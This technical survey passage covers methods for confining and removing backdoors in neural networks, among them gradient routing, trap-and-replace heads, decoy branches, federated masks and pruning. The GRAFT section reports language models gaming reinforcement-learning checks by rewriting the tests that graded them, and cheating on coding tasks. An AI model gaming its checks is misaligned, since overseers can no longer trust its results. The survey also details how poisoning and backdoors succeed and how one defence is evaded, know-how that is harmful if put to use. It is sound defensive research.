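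The second test used a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. Labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so biology in other articles went unlabelled. SGTM again gave a better trade-off than filtering, whether the filter removed only biology articles or also those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. On general topics, the SGTM model performed like one trained normally with 5% or 6% less compute (the paper gives both figures).

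A high loss after deletion could mean that the knowledge is still present but hidden. To check this, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of biology and other text until they matched the biology loss of a model trained on everything. This took 92 million biology tokens after SGTM, 92 million after the strict filter and 85 million after the weak one. It took only 13 million after RMU, a method that corrupts a finished model's internal representations of a topic. In another comparison, with filtered models stopped early at a similar general loss, the SGTM model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one, but its biology loss fell faster at first, so some of the knowledge may only have been hidden.

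A network can learn a simple trigger quickly from scratch, so relearning speed should be compared with how fast a matched clean model learns the same trigger. If the model with deleted weights learns it faster than the clean model, part of the backdoor probably remains.

### Absorption and leakage

Cloud and colleagues explain absorption in three steps. Routing the labelled examples builds features in the reserved weights. These features also take part in the forward pass on related unlabelled examples and reduce the error on them. With less error left to correct, training builds less of these features in the other weights.

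The two-weight classifier from the previous section shows how this works if it has a second trigger weight, r, which is reserved:

score = a c + (b + r) t

As before, a tenth of the examples are triggered, with c = −1 and label +1, and the learning rate is 1. Half of the triggered examples are labelled as triggered and update only r, while the other half update all three weights. Each step then changes r twice as much as b, so b is always a third of the total trigger weight. After 100 steps, a is about 3.9, b is 1.9 and r is 3.7. A triggered input scores about +1.7, so the backdoor works. Deleting r lowers the score to about −2.0, and the backdoor fails. Discarding the labelled half of the triggered examples would only have delayed the backdoor, because b would have kept growing until it exceeded a.

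The deletion brings ASR to zero even though a third of the trigger weight is outside r. An input with a trigger three times as strong (t = 3) would still score about +1.7, so it helps to test stronger triggers and look at scores as well as ASR. Deleting r would also have broken the backdoor if all triggered examples had updated all three weights, because b and r would have learned equal shares of the trigger weight. A fall in ASR is therefore evidence for routing only if it is larger than the fall in a model trained without routing.

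Leakage is what the network learns from targeted examples outside the reserved weights. To measure it, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, which showed how much Spanish text produces a given Spanish loss. They then compared these with SGTM models after deletion:

leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run)

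When 20% of the Spanish data (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the SGTM model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so its leakage was about 0.7%. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, and in the largest model it stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish data unlabelled.

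These figures may be too low. Deletion can make the target words artificially improbable, which inflates the loss, so elsewhere in the paper the researchers adjust the output scores after deletion. They did not make this adjustment when measuring leakage, so some of the apparent removal may be superficial.

A low leakage rate is also less reassuring for a backdoor than for a language. If 10,000 triggered examples go unlabelled and leakage is 1%, the remaining weights have learned as much as an ordinary network would from 100 triggered examples, which may be enough for a working backdoor. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow.

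Shilov and colleagues found some direct evidence of absorption. They ran Spanish and English test examples without masks through an SGTM model trained with perfect labels, and compared the size of the gradients with the size of the weights. Spanish examples mainly affected the reserved weights, and English examples mainly affected the others. But the unreserved weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, so gradient norms alone do not explain the low leakage. The direction of the gradients may matter more.

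Results with partial labels are easier to interpret. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave an 800-million-parameter model a small extra module in each MLP block for each of four specialist topics, and left half of the training data unlabelled. They scored each removed topic by the fraction of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss. The average was 0.60 after deleting modules and 0.85 after filtering, so routing removed more than filtering did. They attribute the difference to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly.

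### Reserved adapters in a trained model

A backdoor often enters during fine-tuning, when most of the network has already been trained. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAFT, a method for this stage. GRAFT freezes the pretrained model and adds two adapters of equal size, each consisting of extra neurons in every MLP block. When a monitor flags an example as unwanted behaviour, the example updates only the "forget" adapter. Other examples normally update both. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter.

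Flagged examples would normally update both adapters, so GRAFT doubles their gradient in the forget adapter to make up for the missing update in the other one. The common optimiser Adam would mostly cancel this change, because it divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. GRAFT therefore computes that estimate from the gradient the adapter would have received without routing:

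m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g

v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) ḡ²

The corrected Adam step is proportional to m/√v, where m is a running average of the routed gradient g, and v is a running average of ḡ², the square of the unrouted gradient. β₁ and β₂ set how quickly m and v forget old values. If ḡ is steady at 1 and every recent example was flagged, routing doubles the gradient, so g is 2. Standard Adam computes both averages from g, so its step would be proportional to 2/2 = 1, and the doubling would have no effect. The corrected step is proportional to 2/1 = 2.

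The mask has to act on the gradient before the optimiser receives it, as it does in SGTM. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients, m, and uses it in later steps. If a program masks only the final weight change, the triggered gradient still enters m and moves the unreserved weights on later batches. Adam can also move a weight whose current gradient is zero, because of earlier gradients or weight decay. Roland and colleagues use a separate optimiser for each set of weights, which makes it possible to skip a set entirely.

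In the main experiment with GRAFT, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to solve arithmetic puzzles by reinforcement learning. It could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer, and the monitor flagged only the crudest way of doing this. Before the researchers deleted one of its two adapters, the model cheated this way on up to 38% of puzzles. Afterwards, cheating of all kinds fell to nearly zero. When both adapters learned from every example, the model still cheated on about 22% of puzzles after one adapter was deleted. The fall was therefore due at least partly to routing, not just to deleting half of the added neurons.

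This is weak evidence about unlabelled triggered examples, though. The kinds of cheating the monitor could not detect never emerged during training, so the forget adapter had little to absorb. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own examples, but a poisoned dataset contains unlabelled triggered examples regardless of what the model does.

In a supervised experiment closer to that situation, Ward and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on coding transcripts, half of which contained cheating, and labelled a fifth of the cheating ones. When prompted to cheat, the model cheated on none of 99 test tasks after deletion, compared with roughly 80% without routing. But a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%, so deletion reduced cheating below a clean model's level instead of restoring that level. Without the prompt, GRAFT and the unrouted control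 both cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks. Each result comes from a single training run.

Ward and colleagues also looked for absorption in small exploratory experiments and did not find the strong separation of gradient norms that Shilov's group had reported. They suggest that another mechanism may contribute, in which the forget adapter already makes the unwanted behaviour likely, so unlabelled examples of it produce only small gradients everywhere. The difference between these mechanisms may not matter for removing a backdoor, but it matters for claims about where the network learned the trigger, because small gradients can still fall mostly outside the reserved weights.

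### Choosing what to reserve

If the reserved set is too small or the masks are too strict, the network may never learn the targeted behaviour properly, leaving little for deletion to remove. This happened with biology in the standard version of SGTM. Even before deletion, an ordinary model could have reached the same biology loss with 85% less compute. Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser version that reserved 256 MLP neurons per layer instead of 64 and let biology text update the down-projections and embeddings. This reduced the compute penalty before deletion to 30%. After deletion, the penalty was still 88%, compared with 99% for the standard version. The equivalent check for a backdoor is to measure ASR before deletion. If it is already low, a low ASR afterwards does not show where the backdoor was.

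If too much of the model is reserved, ordinary learning can end up in weights that the analyst later deletes. Roland and colleagues made each module about a tenth of the size of the main MLP and varied how strictly they routed. In their 800-million-parameter model, labelled specialist examples updated the shared weights half the time, yet deleting modules still worked nearly as well as filtering the data when all the labels were present. That much leakage may be harmless for nuclear physics but too much for a trigger that takes few examples to learn.

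Masking every layer removes the need to guess where in the network the trigger detector will form. In the Wikipedia test, versions of SGTM that left the down-projections or all attention heads unmasked had lower losses on general and related topics, but a worse overall trade-off than full SGTM and both filters.

Embeddings, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, are another possible leak. In the bilingual test, Spanish examples could update this table because Spanish contains many tokens that English does not. The models also used the table to score possible next tokens, so those updates could affect the output directly. A trigger phrase made of ordinary words should not need new embeddings, so triggered examples can probably be blocked from updating the table. The final layer of an image classifier needs similar care, since every triggered example pushes up the bias of the target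 class. Many image networks also keep running averages of their activations for normalisation, and a gradient mask does not stop triggered examples from changing those averages.

Labels can miss triggered examples or mark clean ones as triggered. If a clean example is marked as triggered, the model stores what it learns from that example in the reserved weights and loses it when those weights are removed. Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of error in the bilingual test. When some Spanish was unlabelled, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did in most settings, and its advantage was especially large when 40% to 80% of the Spanish was labelled. SGTM also had higher English loss than filtering in most settings.

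Those errors were random, whereas a trigger detector is more likely to miss a particular kind of example, such as one with a faint or partly hidden trigger. Absorption then has to extend from the examples the detector labels to the kind it misses. An experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggests that this can happen. They routed only the word "California" to one dimension of a language model's activations, and that dimension also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Florida.

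### Tests with a real trigger

No published work appears to have tested gradient masking during training on a planted trigger when only some of the triggered examples are labelled as such. The closest experiment is in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025), which starts with image classifiers that have already learned a backdoor. The method adds neurons to the trained network, trains the original weights not to predict the labels of the known triggered images, and then retrains the whole network on all the data. During retraining, all known triggered images pass through the same randomly chosen path in the new neurons, while each other image has its own random path. The new neurons are then deleted.

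With half of the triggered images known, the original network initially gave 99.0% of the triggered training images the backdoor's label. After five passes through the data, the original part of the network did so for only about 10%, which is chance level with ten classes, so the unknown triggered images had not restored the backdoor. Redirection was only part of the method. Averaged over three kinds of corrupted data and ten labelling rates, the full method restored the correct label on 81.2% of corrupted images, compared with 77.3% without redirection. The masks also acted in the forward pass, so the experiment did not test gradient masking alone.

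Schoepf and colleagues also used a shared path during the original training. When every triggered image was labelled, the reserved neurons captured the backdoor. The researchers left partial labels to future work. Example-tied dropout, an older method that gives every image its own path, did not remove the backdoor at all. Because many images contained the trigger, the network learned it in the neurons common to all images. Triggered examples therefore need to share the same reserved weights.

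A direct test of gradient masking would train five kinds of model from the same starting weights, with several seeds and at least two different triggers:

| Model | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Matched clean model | Gives the ASR and relearning speed to expect without a backdoor |
| Ordinary training on all the data | Confirms that the network learns the backdoor |
| Labelled triggered examples discarded | Shows what filtering achieves with the same labels |
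| Reserved weights but no routing | Shows what deletion does by itself |
| Reserved weights with routing | Tests the method |

The experimenter should vary the share of triggered examples that are labelled, say from 10% to 100%. In some runs the labels should be random, and in others they should cover only one version of the trigger, such as the brightest squares. The experimenter should measure ASR and clean accuracy before and after deletion, and also test stronger triggers. To measure leakage, the experimenter would also train ordinary models on different numbers of triggered examples and find how many give the same ASR as the routed model after deletion. This comparison works only where ASR is well below 100% and above the clean model's level, since otherwise very different numbers of examples give the same ASR.

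If absorption works for triggers, then when labels are incomplete, the routed model should have a lower ASR after deletion than both the filtered and unrouted models, with similar clean accuracy. If its ASR is lower than only the filtered model's, the deletion rather than the routing may explain the difference, as it could in the three-weight example.

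## Trapping a trigger without knowing which examples are poisoned

Gradient routing needs labels for at least some of the triggered examples. When there are none, a method can sometimes rely on the trigger being easier to learn than the real task. A white square that always comes with the label 4 is a simpler pattern than the shape of a handwritten 4, so a small or shallow part of the network can learn it, usually early in training. Some training methods therefore include a small part in the network to learn the trigger, then discard or replace it afterwards. Lockdown, a method for models that many participants train together, relies instead on most participants having no triggered examples.

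### How early networks learn triggers

The main evidence comes from *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021). They trained WideResNet-16-1, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with nine kinds of backdoor, poisoning 10% of the images each time. In all nine, the average loss fell much faster on triggered examples than on clean ones during the first few epochs. In six, the triggered loss was almost zero after two epochs. The triggered loss also fell faster when the backdoor had a higher final ASR or when more of the data was poisoned.

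The three slower backdoors were SIG, which adds faint stripes to the whole image, and two that target the network's internal features. SIG is a clean-label backdoor, meaning its triggered training images truly belong to the target class. The network can fit their labels by recognising the object, so it has less need to learn the stripes.

Early learning does not make it safe to simply delete the examples with the lowest loss. Some triggered examples still have a high loss after several epochs, and some backdoors work with only 50 or 100 triggered examples. If the analyst waits until about epoch 20, many clean examples have a low loss too. Li and colleagues keep the two groups apart by changing the loss ℓ of each example to

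sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ

with γ = 0.5. Whenever an example's loss drops below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. This holds clean examples near the threshold, while the loss on triggered examples falls too quickly for the correction to hold it there. After 20 epochs, the method isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. It then raises the loss on those examples while training normally on the rest.

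On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average ASR of ten kinds of backdoor from about 98% to 7.7%. It worked less well on Blend, a trigger that faintly mixes a second picture into the whole image. Blend's ASR stayed at 16% to 25% on three datasets, and Li and colleagues suspect this is because clean photographs contain similar patterns. The method can also lower accuracy if the data are not poisoned, because the isolated examples are then all clean. Li and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 88.4% in that case, but Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) got only 72.7% in *Trap and Replace*, using the settings meant for poisoned data.

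In *Partial train and isolate, mitigate backdoor attack*, Li and Gao (2024) widen the gap in loss by freezing part of the network. Freezing is a gradient mask that treats every example alike. They train one ResNet-50 normally and another with the first 10% of its layers frozen. The partly frozen network does worse on ordinary images but can still learn the trigger. They use its losses to pick out the most suspicious tenth of the data, then make the normally trained network unlearn those examples. In four experiments, each with a different trigger, ASR fell from 93–100% to below 1%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

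Both methods sort examples, so a low final attack success rate does not show which weights had learned the trigger. Gradient routing could use the isolated examples as labeled data, but they would cover only the triggered examples that were easiest for the network to learn.

### A classification head that can be replaced

Trap and Replace tries to keep the backdoor in the last few layers. Wang and colleagues divide the network into a large stem, which turns the image into features, and a small classification head, which turns the features into a label. In WideResNet-16-1, the stem has 11 convolutional layers and the head has two more plus the final layer. During training they attach a second head that tries to rebuild the original image from the stem's features. The whole network trains on the poisoned data with the loss

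L = L_classification + 10 × L_reconstruction

where L_reconstruction measures the difference between the rebuilt image and the original, with a small penalty for roughness. Afterwards they discard the reconstruction head, reset the classification head to random weights and train it again on a small set of clean images. The stem stays frozen during this second stage.

The reconstruction loss discourages the stem from learning the backdoor itself. Suppose the trigger is meant to make the model classify automobiles as aeroplanes. If the stem gave triggered automobiles the same features as aeroplanes, it would lose the details needed to reconstruct the automobile. The reconstruction loss makes the stem keep those details, so the head has to learn to connect the trigger with the aeroplane label. The stem's features probably still contain the trigger, since it is part of the image, but the new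 head doesn't use it because no clean image links it to a label.

Wang and colleagues tested up to ten kinds of backdoor on three datasets: CIFAR-10, the traffic-sign benchmark GTSRB, and a 12-class subset of ImageNet. They poisoned 10% of the training images. The clean set was 5% of the size of the training set for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and 10% for the ImageNet subset.

| Dataset | Kinds of backdoor | Average ASR before and after | Average clean accuracy before and after |
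|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 98% → 4.7% | 89% → 82.9% |
| GTSRB | 9 | 97.9% → 1.4% | 96.4% → 95.2% |
| ImageNet, 12 classes | 4 | 96.2% → 6.2% | 74.5% → 72.0% |

The highest remaining attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 12.7%, for a watermark trigger. Most of the loss in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from the method itself, since accuracy also fell from 89.8% to 83.9% when the training data contained no triggers.

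Replacing the head would lower ASR to some extent wherever the backdoor was, so the ablation (a rerun with one component left out) is the more informative result. Wang and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with four triggers:

| Trigger | ASR with a new head but no reconstruction loss | ASR with both |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 99.99% | 0.7% |
| Watermark | 51.9% | 12.0% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 27.0% | 0.01% |
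| Patch and noise, true labels | 45.8% | 5.4% |

After ordinary training, the stem alone held enough of the backdoor to restore it when a new head was trained only on clean images. The reconstruction loss prevented most of this recovery. Without a new head, the loss had almost no effect on ASR, which stayed between 92% and 100%.

The results also depended on the weight of the reconstruction loss. For the faint noise trigger, ASR was 53.8% with a weight of 1 and 0.7% with a weight of 10. Raising the weight to 20 did not help further and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points.

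A plot of the stem's features for the same trigger is consistent with the ablation. Without the reconstruction loss, the features of triggered automobile images lay among those of aeroplanes. With the loss, they lay among those of clean automobiles. The plot covers only one trigger and two classes, projected to two dimensions, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not establish it for the other backdoors.

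The analyst still has to choose where to divide the network. When the head was only the final layer, ASR stayed above 96% on all four triggers tested. When it had five layers, ASR was at most 13.8%, but clean accuracy fell to 73–77% because 2,500 clean images were too few to retrain so many weights. Clean accuracy also fell as the clean set shrank. With 250 clean images and the standard head, the faint noise trigger's ASR was still below 1%, but clean accuracy was 72%.

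### A decoy branch beside the main network

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes Trapping and Removing, a method that needs no clean images. It adds a short branch from the input directly to the final layer, in parallel with the main network. For WideResNet-16-1, this branch has only two convolutional blocks. The short branch and the main network share the final layer, and the model's output is a weighted average of their predicted probabilities. After training, the analyst deletes the short branch.

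In an initial experiment with equal weights and five triggers, the short branch had a higher ASR and a lower clean accuracy than the main network during the first epochs. Part of the explanation is that a short branch can learn a simple pattern more easily than a complex one. Each block also contains an attention map M, with one number for each position in the image, which multiplies the block's features f:

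f' = ReLU(M) * f

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the backward pass, the gradient that reaches f is also multiplied by ReLU(M). If M is (2, 0.1, −1) at three positions, the gradient doubles at the first, shrinks to a tenth at the second and becomes zero at the third. When a white square always appears in one corner, training soon raises M there, so most of the gradient in the branch comes from that corner. M is therefore a soft mask over image positions, learned without any labels.

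The paper supports this account by comparing the gradients on the two branches' output scores. For triggered examples, the ratio of the short branch's gradient to the main network's was about 1 before training. Within six epochs it passed 20 for a simple patch and 1,000 for SIG, while for clean examples it stayed near 1. These ratios are harder to interpret than they look. If the two branches have equal weight and give the label the probabilities p_h (short branch) and p_o (main network), the ratio for the label's score is

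p_h (1 − p_h) / (p_o (1 − p_o))

This is large if p_o is close to 0, meaning the main network has not learned to predict the label, but it is also large if p_o is close to 1. That could easily happen with SIG, because the main network can predict the label of those images from the object they show. The separate ASRs of the two branches are better evidence.

The short branch's lead does not last. If training continues without further measures, the main network learns the trigger too, and the average ASR for five triggers was 91%. From the second epoch, the method therefore adds four terms to the loss:

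- one pushes the two branches' features for the same image apart;
- one pushes their predictions apart;
- one pushes each branch's features away from the other branch's average features for that label in the previous epoch;
- one holds the short branch's features close to its own average from the previous epoch.

The method also weights the two branches separately for each image, giving more weight to the less confident one. If the short branch has already learned some easy clean images, the main network gets most of the weight on those images and can learn them too. Fixed equal weights also brought the ASR of a simple patch to zero, but clean accuracy was 82%, compared with about 90% for the full method.

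For networks trained from scratch, the final ASRs are very low. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average ASR over ten kinds of backdoor fell from 94.5% to 0.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.4%. With WideResNet-16-1 on GTSRB, the average ASR over seven kinds of backdoor fell from 91.3% to 0.1%.

Fine-tuning is an easier case because a pretrained network already has good features for ordinary images, and triggered images tend to form a separate group. The paper tested three vision transformers fine-tuned on ImageNet with 10% of the data poisoned. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from about 98% to below 1% in all three, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points. The size of the branch made little difference, and even a single transformer block reduced ASR to 2.7% in the largest model.

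In networks trained from scratch, size mattered a lot for complex triggers such as WaNet, which warps each image slightly, and Dynamic, which gives each image its own pattern.

| Short branch | ASR, simple patch | ASR, WaNet | ASR, Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 0% | 81.7% | 86.3% |
| Two blocks (standard) | 0% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Three blocks | 0% | 80.4% | 65.2% |
| Two blocks without attention | 0% | 81.4% | 88.1% |

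The complex triggers thus required attention, while the simple patch did not. Leaving out any of the four loss terms also allowed the main network to learn the WaNet and Dynamic backdoors. The paper suggests adjusting the branch for new kinds of backdoor, but an analyst who doesn't know the trigger can't measure ASR to tell which branch size works.

At the end of training, the short branch had an ASR of 100% and the main network had an ASR of almost 0%. This isn't clear evidence of confinement, because the short branch had come to assign every image to the target class, which gives an ASR of 100% whether or not the branch responds to the trigger. Its clean accuracy was therefore only about 10%.

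The main network may also respond to the trigger. The paper describes a triggered image that the main network assigned to a wrong class, other than the target, with a probability of almost 1. It says the main network often gives triggered images arbitrary wrong labels because the loss is lower when it disagrees with the short branch. If a network classifies about 90% of clean images correctly but assigns triggered ones to wrong classes with high confidence, it probably still detects the trigger. The paper does not report recovery accuracy, which would count these errors.

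### Separate masks for each participant

In federated learning, many participants train one shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends out the current weights, every participant trains them on its own data, and the server averages the changes. A participant who trains on triggered examples can therefore add a backdoor to everyone's model. *Lockdown* (Huang, Hu and colleagues) found such backdoors hard to remove afterwards with a pruning mask. Pruning enough to bring ASR down to about 30% also lowered clean accuracy by some 35 points, because the channels that responded to the trigger did not stand out from the others.

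Their method gives each participant i a parameter mask m_i, which keeps a quarter of the weights. The participant receives only those weights and updates them with

w ← w − η m_i * ∇L_i(w)

where L_i is the loss on its own data. The mask thus depends on who holds an example, and nobody has to know whether the example is triggered. All participants start with the same mask, which then changes a little in each round. After training, a participant drops the smallest weights in its mask. At the start of the next round, it adds the same number of weights from outside the mask, choosing those with the largest gradients on its own data. Participants with triggered examples should therefore add weights that help to detect the trigger, and the others should have little reason to add them.

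After the last round, the server counts how many masks contain each weight and sets to zero any weight that appears in fewer than half of them. With 40 participants, a weight that appears in all 4 malicious masks and 10 honest ones has a count of 14, so the server removes it. Honest participants whose masks lacked that weight trained without it, much as SGTM switches off the reserved weights for clean examples, which should make the removal less damaging. Removing the rare weights raised clean accuracy, in some settings by as much as 60 points.

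In the main experiment, 4 of 40 participants had poisoned half of their CIFAR-10 images. Huang and colleagues also measured recovery accuracy:

| Data split and method | ASR | Clean accuracy | Recovery accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, ordinary averaging | 66.1% | 91.0% | 32.9% |
| Even, Lockdown | 7.1% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| Uneven, ordinary averaging | 86.4% | 88.8% | 13.0% |
| Uneven, Lockdown | 3.4% | 86.1% | 82.2% |

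With Lockdown, the final model therefore usually recognises what a triggered image shows.

Two comparisons indicate that both changing the masks and using fewer weights matter. With fixed masks, ASR was 49.4% on evenly split data and 85.3% on unevenly split data. When participants added weights at random, ASR was 13.0% and 17.2%, compared with 1.4% and 2.2% in the same test when they chose weights by gradient. Lockdown also tended to work better when malicious participants poisoned more of their data. With unevenly split data, ASR fell from 7.6% when they poisoned 5% of their images to 3.3% when they poisoned 80%, probably because their masks then differed more from honest participants' masks.

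The method assumes that participants follow the rules for updating their masks. When malicious participants kept their initial mask instead, ASR rose to 63.5% with evenly split data and 86.3% with unevenly split data. With the default settings, a participant exchanges at most about 1% of each layer's weights over the 200 rounds, so almost all of the initial mask survives the final count. Making the honest masks change much faster brought ASR back below 5% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. This did not address a second attack, in which malicious participants knew which weights the server would keep and trained only those. ASR was then 44.7% with evenly split data, and Huang and colleagues state that Lockdown cannot defend against this attack. They consider it unlikely because participants do not normally see each other's masks.

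Lockdown also provides some direct evidence about where in the network the trigger was. In one model, a filter in the last convolutional layer had large weights in a malicious participant's mask, but not in an honest participant's mask or in the final model. Its strongest connection was to "horse", the target class. In a two-layer network trained on MNIST, the first-layer weights in a malicious participant's mask showed the outline of the plus-shaped trigger, which was missing from the final model. These are single examples, and Huang and colleagues did not test whether removing that filter alone would disable the backdoor.

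### Requirements, costs and evidence of confinement

The loss of accuracy from each method is easiest to compare on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, where any loss is due to the method alone. The networks differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Needed besides the poisoned data | Loss of clean accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap and Replace | A few thousand clean images | 5.9 points | An extra head during training, then retraining of the classification head |
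| Trapping and Removing | Nothing | 0.8 points | 27% more training time |
| Lockdown | A majority of honest participants, and masks that follow the rules | 1.0 to 3.4 points | None in communication, which falls by three quarters |

Trap and Replace has the best evidence that training changed where the network learned the trigger, because its ablation replaces the same head after training with and without the reconstruction loss. But the head also contains much of the ordinary classifier, so it is not specific to the backdoor. Lockdown removes a more specific set of weights and preserves the correct response to triggered images, but its evidence about individual weights is only visual. Trapping and Removing has the lowest ASRs but the weakest evidence that it confined the backdoor, since its main network may still detect the trigger and respond with a different wrong label.

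None of the three studies copied the trapped weights into a clean model to see whether they carry the backdoor. For Trap and Replace, this would mean attaching the original classification head to the stem of a matched clean model. The clean model would also have to be trained with the reconstruction loss.

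## Finding trigger-related weights in a trained model

An analyst who receives a finished model can no longer control how it learned the trigger, but can still search for a parameter mask that removes the backdoor and keeps the ordinary task. The search has six steps:

1. Choose the unit to mask, such as single weights, attention heads or channels (a channel is the output of one convolutional filter).
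2. Choose the data for the search and set other inputs aside for testing.
3. Write an objective that is low when the masked model does the ordinary task and ignores the trigger.
4. Add a sparsity penalty, which keeps the number of removed units small.
5. Round the mask to zeros and ones with a threshold.
6. Measure ASR, clean accuracy and recovery accuracy with the rounded mask on the held-out inputs.

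The last step requires triggered inputs. A researcher who planted the backdoor has them, but a defender usually doesn't, so they can only measure accuracy on clean inputs.

Masking out weights can lower the attack success rate (ASR) just by damaging the network, so a lower ASR alone does not show that those weights held the trigger.

### When the trigger is known

With a known trigger, the analyst can optimise the mask directly. A suitable objective is

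L(clean inputs) + β L(triggered inputs with true labels) + λ × (share of units removed)

where L is the loss of the masked model, and β and λ set the weight of the other two terms. The true labels matter. If the second term only pushed triggered images away from the target class, the search could succeed by deleting the features of that class, or by giving triggered images some other wrong label.

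The sparsity penalty favours the smallest mask that disables the backdoor, which may leave other trigger-related weights in place. The three-weight classifier from the section on gradient routing gave a triggered input a score of +1.7, and deleting the reserved trigger weight r lowered this to −2.0. Deleting only the other trigger weight, b = 1.9, lowers the score to −0.2, which also brings ASR to zero. Either one-weight mask therefore passes the test, although both weights respond to the trigger. Measuring how much the trigger still changes the score would reveal the remaining weight.

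*Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a simpler method for detectors of malicious network traffic. The analyst compares each neuron's response to clean and triggered inputs, ranks the neurons by their contribution to the attack success rate (ASR), and zeroes the highest-ranked ones first. The analyst measures ASR after each round and stops once it falls below a set threshold, then fine-tunes the model on clean data to restore its accuracy.

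Localisation should be judged by the ASR before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning alone can remove a backdoor. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, Lin, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored CIFAR-10 network on clean images without pruning it, and the ASR of a simple patch trigger fell from 95.0% to 1.5%.

Any ranking also needs a cut-off, and there may be no clear gap in the scores at which to place it. A common score is the trigger activation change, the average difference in a channel's output between an image with the trigger and the same image without it. In their 2024 survey, Dunnett and colleagues note that most filters in published measurements respond to the trigger to some degree, and that the scores do not form two clusters. The "backdoor channels" are then those that score above a threshold chosen within a continuous range.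 The score also measures where the trigger changes activations, and the network may have learned the trigger elsewhere.

### Substitutes for an unknown trigger

An analyst with only clean data cannot include the loss on triggered inputs in the objective, so each of the following methods replaces that loss with another sign that a unit belongs to the backdoor.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), from 2021, looks for neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their weights. It gives each neuron a mask entry m and solves

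min over m of: α L(m * w, b) + β max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) * w, (1 + ξ) * b)

where w stands for the weights, b for the biases, and L for the loss on clean images. The inner maximisation finds the most harmful rescaling of each neuron's weights and bias, with δ and ξ between −ε and ε. The outer minimisation finds a mask that keeps the loss low even under that rescaling. A threshold then rounds the mask.

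ANP is based on the idea that a neuron that detects the trigger can be just below its firing threshold on clean images. For example, a neuron that receives 0.5 from its inputs and has a bias of −0.6 stays off. If ANP can change the input weights and bias by up to 40% (ε = 0.4), the worst case raises the input contribution to 0.70 and the bias to −0.36. The neuron then has an activation of 0.34. If its outgoing weight to the target class is 20, it adds 6.8 to that class's score, even though the image contains no trigger. Backdoored networks tend to predict the target class when ANP perturbs them. But an ordinary neuron with a strong effect on one class could be just as sensitive, so this is only indirect evidence that a sensitive neuron detects the trigger.

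Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, found two cases in which Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) fails. With only 10 clean images, the perturbed network's errors were spread evenly over the classes instead of concentrated on the target class. In a small VGG network, it was hard to find a pruning threshold that gave both a low attack success rate and a high clean accuracy. They attribute these failures to the size of the unit being pruned, since pruning a neuron at a normalisation layer removes a whole channel, even if the ordinary task also uses it.

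Their own method, Adversarial Weight Masking (AWM), masks single weights and perturbs the images instead of the network:

min over m of: α L(x; m * θ) + β max over Δ of L(x + Δ; m * θ) + γ Σ m

The pattern Δ is the same for every clean image x, and a limit on the sum of its absolute values keeps it small. It serves as a reconstructed trigger, but the objective only requires it to cause errors, so it may be an ordinary adversarial pattern unrelated to the backdoor. In the paper's printed algorithm, the update signs for both Δ and m are the reverse of what this objective requires. The last term pushes all mask entries towards zero. Dunnett and colleagues note in the survey that this term grows with the size of the network, so a value of γ that suits one architecture may not suit another.

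Chai and Chen keep AWM's mask soft to avoid a threshold and to preserve weights that the ordinary task needs. As a result, the method does not identify a definite set of weights.

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), from 2023, first raises the model's loss on clean images until the model has unlearned the ordinary task, which is supposed to leave the backdoor intact. It then freezes the weights and trains a mask to bring the loss on clean images back down. RNP treats the filters that the mask suppresses during this recovery as backdoor filters and prunes them from the original model. The argument for this depends on the model's errors after unlearning favouring the target class, so that suppressing the backdoor filters helps it recover. Dunnett and colleagues found that a set of feature maps supported this, but that it had not been checked across a range of settings.

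Lin and colleagues, in 2024, kept the unlearning step and dropped the mask search. They score each neuron by how far its weights move while the model unlearns the clean task:

change of neuron k = Σ |weight after unlearning − weight before|

Each neuron's score sums the changes in its weights during clean unlearning. In four backdoored networks, the neurons that changed most during clean unlearning also changed most when the model unlearned triggered images. Lin and colleagues explain this by the neurons' activations. High-scoring neurons responded strongly to the trigger, and their responses rose during clean unlearning and fell when the model unlearned triggered images. At every mask size, their score overlapped more with the trigger activation change than the rankings from ANP, RNP and two other methods did.

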